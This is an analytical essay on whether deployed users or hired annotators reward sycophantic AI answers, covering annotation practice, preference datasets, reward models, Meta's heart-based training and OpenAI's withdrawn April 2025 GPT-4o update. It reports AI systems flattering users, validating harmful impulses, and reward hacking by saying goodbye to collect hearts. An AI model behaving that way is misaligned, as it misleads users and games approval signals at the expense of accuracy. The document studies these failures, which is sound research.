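Suppose that raters choose the answer that matches their own view 70% of the time, and that every prompt supports rent control. If the users who wrote the prompts rate the answers, the answer that agrees with the prompt wins 70% of the time. If the raters are annotators who are evenly split on rent control, that answer wins only half the time. If 80% of the annotators support rent control, it wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). In this example, annotators favour their own views as strongly as users do, but this favours the prompt's writer only to the extent that the annotators agree with the writer.

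It is less clear which motive makes agreement pleasant. Swann's theory concerns beliefs about oneself, so it doesn't cover a belief about rent. But being right can make a person feel intelligent, which would be self-enhancement. A political view can also be part of how people see their group. Ashokkumar and Swann report that people disparaged whoever gave them overly positive feedback about their group identities. An annotator could therefore dislike an answer that praises their own side too much, although the experiment tested a very different situation.

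Annotators' views of themselves can also affect their standards for other people's work. Dunning and colleagues cite research in which people value the abilities they excel in and devalue the ones they lack. An annotator who is proud of writing plain prose might favour criticism of an ornate story and praise of a plain one. Their self-regard would then affect their ratings without making them favour praise more in general.

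A different objection is that annotators may imagine themselves as the author, and InstructGPT's instructions encouraged something similar in borderline cases. The experiments with Chris give this some support, since people protected their self-image even when the descriptions of their behaviour were hypothetical. But those participants imagined new facts about themselves, whereas an annotator has to imagine being a stranger who wrote a story.

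An annotator can imagine that a stranger would enjoy praise, but is less likely to imagine the stranger's long-held belief about their talent, or their doubts about it. An annotator who pictures a typical beginner may therefore assume the beginner wants encouragement, and reward praise even when the real beginner would have rejected it. The rating would then reflect a guess about the user's self-enhancement motive and miss the user's other motives.

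Annotators also want to look competent to their employer. Swann and colleagues describe the simple form of self-enhancement as trying to make others think well of oneself. This motive concerns the quality of the annotator's rating, not the praise in the answer, so which answer it favors depends on what the annotator thinks the employer wants. Choosing the candid answer makes the annotator look careful if the instructions emphasize accuracy, but the flattering answer is safer if the instructions emphasize warmth. An annotator who expects the employer to compare their choices with other people's might choose whatever they think most annotators would choose.

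An annotator might also want to show good taste by finding fault. None of this is established for paid raters of AI answers. If it does happen, an employer's instructions could make annotators reward praise more than users do, and the fourth premise would fail.

### When users need the truth

Some users need a correct answer more than a pleasant one. If a programmer asks an assistant to check their code and it praises code that doesn't work, the programmer finds out when the program crashes a minute later and has a reason to rate the answer badly.

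This objection has less to do with self-assessment than it seems to. The programmer wants a working program and may not care what the bug implies about their ability. A practical goal can outweigh all three self-motives, most easily when something outside the conversation checks the answer before the user rates it. A magazine might take months to reply to the short story, and might reject it without explaining what was wrong. If the beginner asks whether they behaved well in a quarrel, nothing may ever settle the question. Users' demand for truth should therefore protect against flattery most in requests about code and least in requests for endorsement.

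Even in code, an assistant can flatter while answering correctly, for example by fixing a bug and telling the programmer that their design is brilliant. If the program works, the programmer has no reason to penalize the compliment, and self-enhancement gives them a reason to like it. Testing the code reveals false agreement about whether it works, but not overpraise of the design.

Truth can also matter to people who want to get better, a fourth motive that Sedikides and Hepper describe in *Self-Improvement*. They write that people sometimes prefer feedback that threatens their self-image now but is likely to be useful later, especially after something has boosted them, such as a success or a good mood. A beginner who plans to revise the story tonight has more use for the advice to cut the opening than one who considers the story finished, and may choose the candid answer even though it hurts.

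The objection therefore only limits the argument. Praise should raise users' ratings most when the answer concerns something they care about, when they can't quickly check it for errors, and when they don't intend to act on criticism.

### Two beginners and one stranger

For a beginner who is sure of their talent, self-enhancement and self-verification both favour the flattering answer. Self-assessment does little to counter them, because the beginner has almost no doubt to settle. The main exception is a beginner with more specific self-views. One who believes they write fine sentences but slow openings could find the candid answer accurate on both points, because it praises the sentences and recommends cutting the opening.

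Someone who has believed for years that they write badly may like the flattering answer on a first reading, and may reward it if they rate it at once. If they stop to compare it with what they believe, they should become wary and prefer the candid answer. They might like an answer even more if it only agreed that the story is poor, because it would confirm their belief without mentioning the story's clear sentences.

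Such an answer could be sycophantic. If the story were good, an assistant that called it poor to suit its author would be pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. The assistant would be agreeing with the user's belief about their own work, but that would mean criticizing the work rather than praising it. The measure that Vennemeyer and colleagues use would not detect this, because it counts any shortfall in praise as zero.

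An assistant built to please may have conflicting goals. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes instructions that tell a strongly sycophantic assistant to agree with the user's beliefs and to make the user feel confident. If the user says they can't write, the assistant cannot easily do both.

The wording of praise may affect whether this beginner accepts it. In research that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people with low self-esteem who thought about a compliment in concrete terms were as pleased by it as people with high self-esteem. They could enjoy it without comparing it with their general view of themselves. So a beginner who thinks they write badly might reject "a rare new voice" but accept praise for one line of dialogue. Self-verification would then push ratings towards answers that praise less and praise more specifically.

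Many beginners fit neither description. Someone who has just written a first story may have no settled view of their ability, so self-verification would have little effect. Self-enhancement and self-assessment would then compete, and which is stronger could depend on whether they had a good day.

The stranger sees the same story and the same answers whichever beginner wrote the story, so the stranger's choice can't depend on what the writer thinks of themselves unless the prompt reveals it. If the writer admits they think they have no talent, the stranger may feel sorry for them and pick the kinder answer. The stranger would then reward praise more than the writer does, contrary to the general argument.

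### Predictions for each kind of rater

The table compares a user who rates an answer about themselves with an annotator who rates the same answer given to a stranger. It assumes that the answers are otherwise equally useful and that they won't soon be tested outside the conversation. Every entry is an inference from the psychology of feedback between people, not a measured result about ratings of AI answers.

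| What the answer offers (inferred effects) | Deployed user, first-person rating | Hired annotator, third-party rating |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of work or traits | Higher rating, especially if the trait matters to the user. Motive: self-enhancement, joined by self-verification if the user already thinks well of their work. Self-assessment may reduce the effect. | No direct effect from self-motives. Goodwill, suspicion or a wish to look competent could move the rating either way. |
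| Agreement with a stated belief | Higher rating for siding with the prompt. Motive: self-enhancement through being right, and self-verification if the belief is part of the user's view of themselves. | Higher rating for siding with the annotator's own belief, even against the prompt. Motives: the same as for the user. |
| Endorsement of conduct | Higher rating for approval. Motive: self-enhancement through seeing oneself as a good person, joined by self-verification if the user already holds that view. | No effect from self-motives unless the annotator has acted in the same way, in which case self-enhancement favours approval. |
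| Confirmation of a low self-view | Higher rating if the view is firm and the user takes time to think. Motive: self-verification. A quick rating should favour praise instead, through self-enhancement. | No direct effect from self-motives. Sympathy for the writer may favour the kinder answer. |

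## What hired annotators' ratings reward

Whether an annotator favours a flattering answer depends on both the annotator and the job. The employer decides which prompts annotators see, what they should count as a good answer and who gets more work, and each of these decisions can encourage or discourage flattery. The choice of prompts also determines whether annotators rate answers given to strangers or to themselves.

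### Judging a customer's prompt

The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT in 2022 did a job close to the paid stranger's. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It first had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers and write answers to delicate prompts, and it favoured people whose judgments matched its researchers'. A candidate who consistently ranked gushing answers first would have done well on the ranking test only if the researchers also liked gushing answers.

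Most prompts came from customers trying models on OpenAI's website. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information, so a contractor knew little about a customer beyond what remained in the text. According to Ouyang and colleagues, customers asked the model to generate text, such as a story, in 45.6% of their prompts and asked open questions in 12.4%. The paper's list of uses has no category for feedback on the customer's own work. Of the prompts for training the reward model, 7.7% were requests for opinions and 1.1% were requests for a moral judgment. The contractors probably had few chances to reward answers that overpraised a customer's story or approved of a customer's conduct.

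While the contractors labelled the reward model's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The evaluation instructions say, for example, that an answer to a prompt asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A contractor who thought that encouragement helps beginners most could have chosen the flattering feedback on the short story under the training instructions and the candid feedback under the evaluation instructions.

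The published excerpts of Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation instructions call for answers that are clear, accurate and kind, but contain no warning against overpraise. The contractors also recorded 12 items of information about each answer, including whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, but none of the items was about flattery.

Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often, on 77.3%. High agreement suggests that annotators apply a similar standard, but that standard could still be too generous, for example if they all overrate warm feedback.

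Employers often check annotators against their own judgments. In the usual method, as Bai and colleagues outline it, researchers carefully label a small set of examples and mix them in with the ordinary tasks. They also give some tasks to several people and compare the results. This gives annotators a reason to choose what the researchers would choose, so it discourages flattery only if the researchers dislike flattery.

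### Judging one's own conversation

Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, rated answers to their own messages. They marked how strong each preference was, and Anthropic dropped the weakest ones. The helpfulness part of the data contains about 118,000 comparisons.

The instructions told workers to judge each answer as its recipient, asking whether it was an honest and reasonable attempt "to either directly help me" or to find out more to help later. They said the assistant should help the way a friend or an expert would, which leaves room for disagreement about a weak short story, since a friend and an editor might give its author very different feedback. They also said that help with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, and that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. Other instructions worked against flattery by telling workers to avoid rewarding false statements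 and saying that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour.

Still, a worker who wrote the prompt did not necessarily have a stake in the answer. Anthropic suggested, for example, that workers copy text from the internet and have the model rewrite it in the style of a newspaper article. A worker who did this had no more reason than a stranger to be proud of the text. Someone who asked about their own marriage or career would have had a stake, but the data has no labels showing which conversations were sincere.

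Anthropic selected workers for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not for whether others agreed with their choices, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. A worker who wrote interesting conversations could therefore keep the job even with an unusual taste for praise. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where workers earned a fixed amount per task and so had an incentive to finish conversations quickly. Anthropic could pay workers hired through Upwork by the hour, and it tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

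When Anthropic reviewed its most active workers, about 20 of them had produced around 80% of the data. If several of those 20 particularly liked encouragement, the whole data set would reflect that preference despite its size. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, in a sample of about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspect was unrepresentative.

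Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations, so an author and an onlooker judged the same pairs of answers. This could have shown whether onlookers are less drawn to answers that agree with the author. But Anthropic wanted to measure quality, and it dropped this method partly because authors who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

### Asking annotators what they prefer

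More recent collections have recruited people because their opinions differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 choices by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose among four answers to each prompt and explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Some of these annotators were certainly judging other people's prompts. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,582 sets of prompt and answers, and at most one of a set's raters can have written its prompt. So at least a tenth of all the choices came from people who hadn't written the prompt. The rest may have come from people who had, which makes Community Alignment a mixture of the stranger's position and the beginner's.

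Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that when they drew four answers from the same model in the usual way, the answers tended to express similar values, so they asked a model to write four answers that represented different values. In one of their examples, a user says they are struggling with a loss, and one answer offers comfort through faith while another gives secular reassurance. Both answers are supportive, so a rater's choice between them shows something about their preferences on religion but little about their preference for flattery. If all four answers called the beginner a rare new voice, no rater could show a preference for candour.

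*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is another mixed case. Its 1,500 participants were crowdworkers, but they had no guidelines defining a good answer, so their ratings should reflect their own taste more than an employer's. They also completed a survey about their background and how they wanted AI systems to behave, and each rating is linked to the rater's survey answers. Researchers could use such answers to check whether people who say they want candour actually choose it. If the survey also covered raters' views on a topic such as rent control, researchers could tell whether raters reward agreement with the prompt or with their own opinion. Most preference data lacks this information about raters.

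### Answers that match the user's beliefs

The best-known evidence that annotators reward agreement comes from Anthropic's data. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness part. For each pair, they had GPT-4 decide which answer was more truthful, which was friendlier and so on, for 23 features in total. A feature scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted a model that predicts the annotator's choice:

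P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is the score on a feature, α is the weight the model learns for it, and σ is a function that turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers score the same on every feature, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. A positive weight means that annotators tended to prefer answers with more of that feature when the other features were equal.

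The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as well as a large reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of the annotators' choices, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views but was otherwise equal would be chosen at most about 56% of the time.

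The "user" in this analysis is the crowdworker who made the choice, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs matched what the rater had just typed. The result cannot show that annotators reward agreement with strangers, although people often cite it as evidence about human raters in general. It is not clear evidence about first-person ratings either, because the worker may have invented the belief for the task.

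Even if the worker was sincere, self-enhancement is only one possible explanation. People normally think an answer that repeats their own belief is correct, so a worker who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia could choose "Sydney" because they wanted the accurate answer. The analysis doesn't rule this out, because it adjusts for truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it, not as the worker did.

The feature also covers more than flattery. GPT-4's task was to identify which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a preference can be as innocent as wanting a short reply. Part of the effect may be that people like assistants to do what they ask. Sharma and colleagues also included questions about friendliness, empathy, optimism and whether an answer was motivating, but none about praise. Their analysis is therefore mainly about agreement and does not show whether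 annotators preferred answers that overpraised someone's work.

### Answers that confirm a stranger's mistake

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues did use third-party raters. They compiled 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that going out in the cold with wet hair gives you a cold. In each prompt, a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people, none of them the user who held the belief, judged each pair without the internet or any other way to check facts.

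The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true. They also made the agreeing answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore shows how raters judge skilled defenses of errors, which are harder to judge than ordinary flattery.

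The crowdworkers had no stake in whether a stranger was right, so wanting to hear that they were right could explain their mistakes only if they shared the misconception. Some probably did, since many people believe the misconception about wet hair. Others may have had no opinion and been persuaded by a well-written argument. Asking the crowdworkers what they believed beforehand would have separated these two groups.

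Annotators can therefore reward sycophancy without enjoying it. If they can't tell that an answer is wrong, they may choose it because it sounds informed. Anthropic's workers had the same difficulty, and often preferred answers with broken web links. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The paid stranger could make a similar mistake about the short story if the flattering answer discussed its symbolism at length and the candid one was brief.

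### What larger counts found in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it, so that they could separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. The support score runs from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. They calculated how often raters preferred the answer with the higher score and subtracted how often raters preferred the one with the lower score. A positive gap means that raters tended to prefer the more supportive answer.

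The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Many comparisons were ties, especially in Community Alignment, where the two answers were equally agreeable 69.8% of the time. Ties explain only part of the difference between the data sets. When one answer was more agreeable, annotators chose it 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and 52% in Community Alignment.

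A reward model turns such percentages into differences in score, usually by making the difference between two answers' scores equal the logarithm of the odds that people will prefer one to the other. If the answers were otherwise equal, an agreeable answer that won 59% of the time would score about 0.36 points higher, and one that won 52% of the time would score about 0.1 points higher. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these numbers only illustrate how the two data sets might affect a reward model differently.

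The table shows the gap for different kinds of claim, in percentage points.

| Claim in the user's message | Anthropic's data | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | −2.3 |
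| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user themselves | Too few cases | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because raters preferred them when the user had a valid point. In both data sets, raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. When a claim needed correcting and only one of the two answers supported it, raters chose the supportive answer 58% of the time in Anthropic's data and about half the time in Community Alignment.

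These results come closest to separating the three forms of flattery, but their categories match those forms only roughly. Validating a factual claim is a form of agreement, and validating a claim about morals or relationships is often endorsement. Anthropic's workers favoured validation much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested, which suggests some resistance to approving bad conduct. Their general preference for validation also fell from 12.5 points when little was at stake to 2.9 when the stakes were high. Praise is the hardest form to isolate, because claims about the user's work share a category with claims about their actions. The score also measures support for something the user said, so if a beginner submitted the story without comment, calling them a rare new voice might not register.

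Community Alignment's annotators disliked validation most when users made unsupported claims about themselves. American annotators disfavoured validation of users' contested claims about themselves by 14.2 points, but favoured validation of invalid factual claims by 10.1 points. This is surprising if the annotators were describing themselves, since self-enhancement should make them welcome validation. If they were reading about strangers, it fits onlookers' suspicion of flattery. But the American figure for claims about the self rests on about 89 choices, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues expanded into 267 pairs, so it could easily be due to chance.

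The labels are uncertain too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, the overall gaps stayed positive in both data sets. But the graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable. Their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than any single row of the table.

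The difference between the two data sets is consistent with people rewarding agreement more when an answer agrees with them personally. Anthropic's workers had written every message, whereas at least some of Community Alignment's annotators had not. But the data sets also differ in the raters' countries, the number of answers on offer, how those answers were generated and what people asked about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to the task, suggesting that annotators asked about values may judge answers differently from workers playing a user.

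According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined four preference data sets for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image too much. Preferred answers had significantly higher rates of it than rejected ones, but the differences were small. Social sycophancy includes approval and emotional validation, so this finding extends the preference for flattery beyond agreement about facts.

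These analyses can't show whether annotators favour agreement with themselves, because of how researchers define sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes sycophancy as agreement between the response and a belief the user has expressed in the prompt. Researchers can detect this agreement without knowing anything about the rater. To test whether annotators favour responses that agree with them, researchers would also need to know who wrote the prompt and what the rater believed.

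### What reward models learn from annotators

Reward models trained on annotators' choices can show what those choices reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on the Anthropic data they analysed. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction of the user's misconception 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

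The large difference between the two kinds of correction suggests that the reward model gave higher scores for explanation, not only for agreement. A sycophantic answer that argues its case at length therefore has a second advantage over a one-line correction, besides pleasing the user. For the short story, candid feedback that explains why the opening drags should do better against flattery than bluntly calling the story weak.

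Bai and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier reward model. In their test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The assistant admits ignorance in one answer and gives a confident explanation with subtle errors in the other. The reward model scored the confident answer much higher. The example involves no flattery, but a reward model that overrates a fluent explanation can also overrate fluent praise. The researchers wrote both answers by hand, so the answers may have been unlike any in the reward model's training data.

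Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general test. They take prompts in which the user's position is false and compare a reward model's average score for answers that endorse it with its average score for answers that don't. The model favours sycophancy on a prompt if the endorsing answers score higher, which they found on a nontrivial fraction of prompts in benchmark data sets. Because the reward model learns from people's choices, they attribute a systematic tilt in its scores to the people who made those choices. However, the test covers only agreement and can't show whether the raters enjoyed being agreed with, shared the false belief or failed to notice the error.

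Annotators can also influence a model by writing answers for it to imitate. OpenAI's contractors did this for InstructGPT before it learned from comparisons, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared data from the two stages in three families of open models. It identified patterns of internal activity that could be used to make each model more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly training texts activated them. In two of the three families, preference data and fine-tuning data activated the patterns about equally on average. In all three, the four most sycophantic data sets were examples to imitate, not comparisons. An annotator who always chose candid feedback over flattery could still make an assistant more flattering by writing overgenerous feedback for it to copy.

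## What deployed users' ratings reward

A deployed user has no guidelines for what counts as a good answer and no employer checking their choices. But the developer decides which buttons to offer and how to count the people who never press them, and both decisions affect what the assistant learns.

### How a product collects ratings

The most familiar signal is thumbs feedback. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says that every response on Claude's website has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and that pressing either one shares the conversation with the company. Someone who has just described their marriage may therefore prefer not to rate the response. Some products use emoji instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which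 Meta calls a Love Reaction.

With either button, the beginner who is told they are a rare new voice rates that answer without seeing the candid one, so they may not realise they could have had useful advice about the opening.

A reward model can still learn from single ratings. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad depending on whether the annotator had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted annotators' preferences only 3% less accurately than one trained on whole pairs. However, the annotators had seen both answers before choosing, so the result doesn't show that people would rate a flattering answer the same way if they had no alternative to compare it with.

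Some products show two answers and ask the user to pick one. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT did this millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices, according to excerpts quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People involved in the training told the newspaper that OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". They also said that prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If so, users were mostly rewarding something else, which could have been flattery, clarity or a pleasant tone.

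In an A/B test, the developer gives different versions of the assistant to different groups of users and compares the groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs feedback, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Patterns of use can favour a version even if no user has compared it with another. For example, if people who receive flattering feedback on their stories come back more often, the flattering version does better in the test.

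Developers can also treat what the user does next as a rating. Han and colleagues list three such signals: whether the user continues the conversation, how positive their next message is, and whether they return the next day. These signals cover users who never press a rating button, but they are hard to interpret. A beginner who leaves after reading candid feedback may be offended or may have gone to rewrite the opening.

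An unhappy reply is also ambiguous. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations where they sought guidance about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other kinds of personal guidance. Sometimes users push back rightly because Claude has misunderstood. But if a developer counted all pushback as dissatisfaction, an answer that correctly told a user they had treated their partner badly could score worse than one that sided with the user.

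### Who chooses to rate

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, and Han and colleagues found that the hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. At least the last two are likely to involve the user's own life or work, so a reward model trained on hearts learns disproportionately from situations in which self-motives can affect ratings.

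Meta labelled each response 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if they didn't, so an answer that a user found useful but didn't heart got the same label as one they hated. If the beginner took the advice to cut the opening but never clicked the heart, the candid answer counted as a 0.

Self-selection can even make the less common opinion look like the more common one. Suppose an assistant flatters 1,000 users, of whom 200 are pleased, 300 are annoyed and the rest don't care. If 5% of the pleased users and 2% of the annoyed ones rate the answer, the developer receives ten thumbs-up and six thumbs-down. The flattery appears to have 62.5% approval, although more users disliked it than liked it. If annoyed users were more likely to rate than pleased ones, the ratings would understate approval instead.

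The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who studied conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. They suggest that as models improve, fewer people may leave feedback about failed tasks, so emotional and personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. The share of first-person ratings could then grow each year even if the developer kept the same feedback button.

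Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would stay. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but enthusiastic people may still be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Retention also doesn't show that an assistant's feedback is accurate, because people can keep returning to one that overrates their stories.

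### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. It usually tests many small changes separately, then combines them. The changes in this update included fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), and each had looked beneficial alone.

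One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used this feedback, among other user signals, to teach its models how to behave. Its second statement describes the new reward as an additional one and says such a signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

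Before release, results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and others said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

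The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night, to reduce the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In the short-story example, such an assistant might call the beginner a rare new voice, agree that every editor is biased against them, and encourage them to resign next week. It might also agree with a beginner who doubts they can write, which would appeal to self-verification instead of self-enhancement.

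A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* of "absurd, unearned praise" and said the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

On April 29 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, in a more detailed "early assessment", it said it believed several changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

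Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, because training responds to their combined score. If the primary signal slightly favours candid feedback on the short story and the thumbs signal strongly favours flattery, the flattering answer can score higher overall. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the thumbs signal contributed.

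It also did not publish ratings split by whether the answers concerned the rater. Users in the A/B tests might have liked praise of their own work, the fresher data, or a friendlier tone in answers about cooking. Without that split, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, the episode can't show that first-person ratings caused the flattery.

The disagreement between users and expert testers looks a little like the one between recipients and onlookers, since the testers had professional distance and were the ones with doubts. But the testers were talking to the model themselves, so it could flatter them too. They also differed from users in experience and in knowing the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

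It isn't clear why users in the tests liked a model that so many people soon complained about. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests that flattery wears off. People may enjoy the first few compliments and discount them once they notice that every idea gets one. But the problem was obvious within two days of the full release, so people gradually tiring of flattery can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If even 1% of them disliked the flattery, that would be five million people, enough to cause an outcry while average ratings stayed high.

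The emergency change to the system prompt mitigated much of the problem without any retraining, so the prompt also had some influence over how much the model flattered people. A Reddit user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* later blamed an earlier prompt's instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI didn't name the prompt as a cause, and the fact that changing it reduced the flattery doesn't prove that the earlier version caused it.

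OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and hold back a model over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing in some cases. These volunteers could notice problems that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't capture, but they would be another self-selected group.

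### What Meta got by training on hearts

Meta's experiment shows more clearly what one user signal rewards, because Han and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of it. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Hearts are rare, so they raised the share of hearted responses in those examples to 10% to give them more influence. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on three rewards: predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' comparisons.

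In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the results as the weight on hearts increased.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
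| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase raises the rate from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many prompts and give many hearts.

The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers did not get longer. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to receive one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call it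 reward hacking when a model exploits something that accompanies approval but isn't the reason for it.

In their introduction, Han and colleagues say the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both got worse in their measurements. The helpfulness score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so the more Meta trained its assistant to please users who give hearts, the less its answers matched what annotators preferred. Still, Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally rose and fell together. They attribute the loss of helpfulness partly to limited training, which left less room to improve it when hearts had more weight.

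None of the measures assessed sycophancy. Users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, pleasant endings and factual answers they thought were correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. One response it scored highly told the user to keep shining their light and know they were loved. That is close to praise of the user, but it could also be kindness to someone having a terrible day.

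The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users who give a heart may also be expressing liking for the chatbot more than judging its answer, and ingratiation affected liking most in Gordon's pooled experiments. Meta didn't test whether users would have rewarded flattery less if asked about accuracy.

### Votes with two answers on the screen

People who vote on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and see two answers, so their votes avoid one weakness of hearts. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by the site's operator, LMArena, examines whether voters prefer a positive tone. A language model sorted answers into five categories from very negative to very positive, and LMArena calculated how often each tone beat the others.

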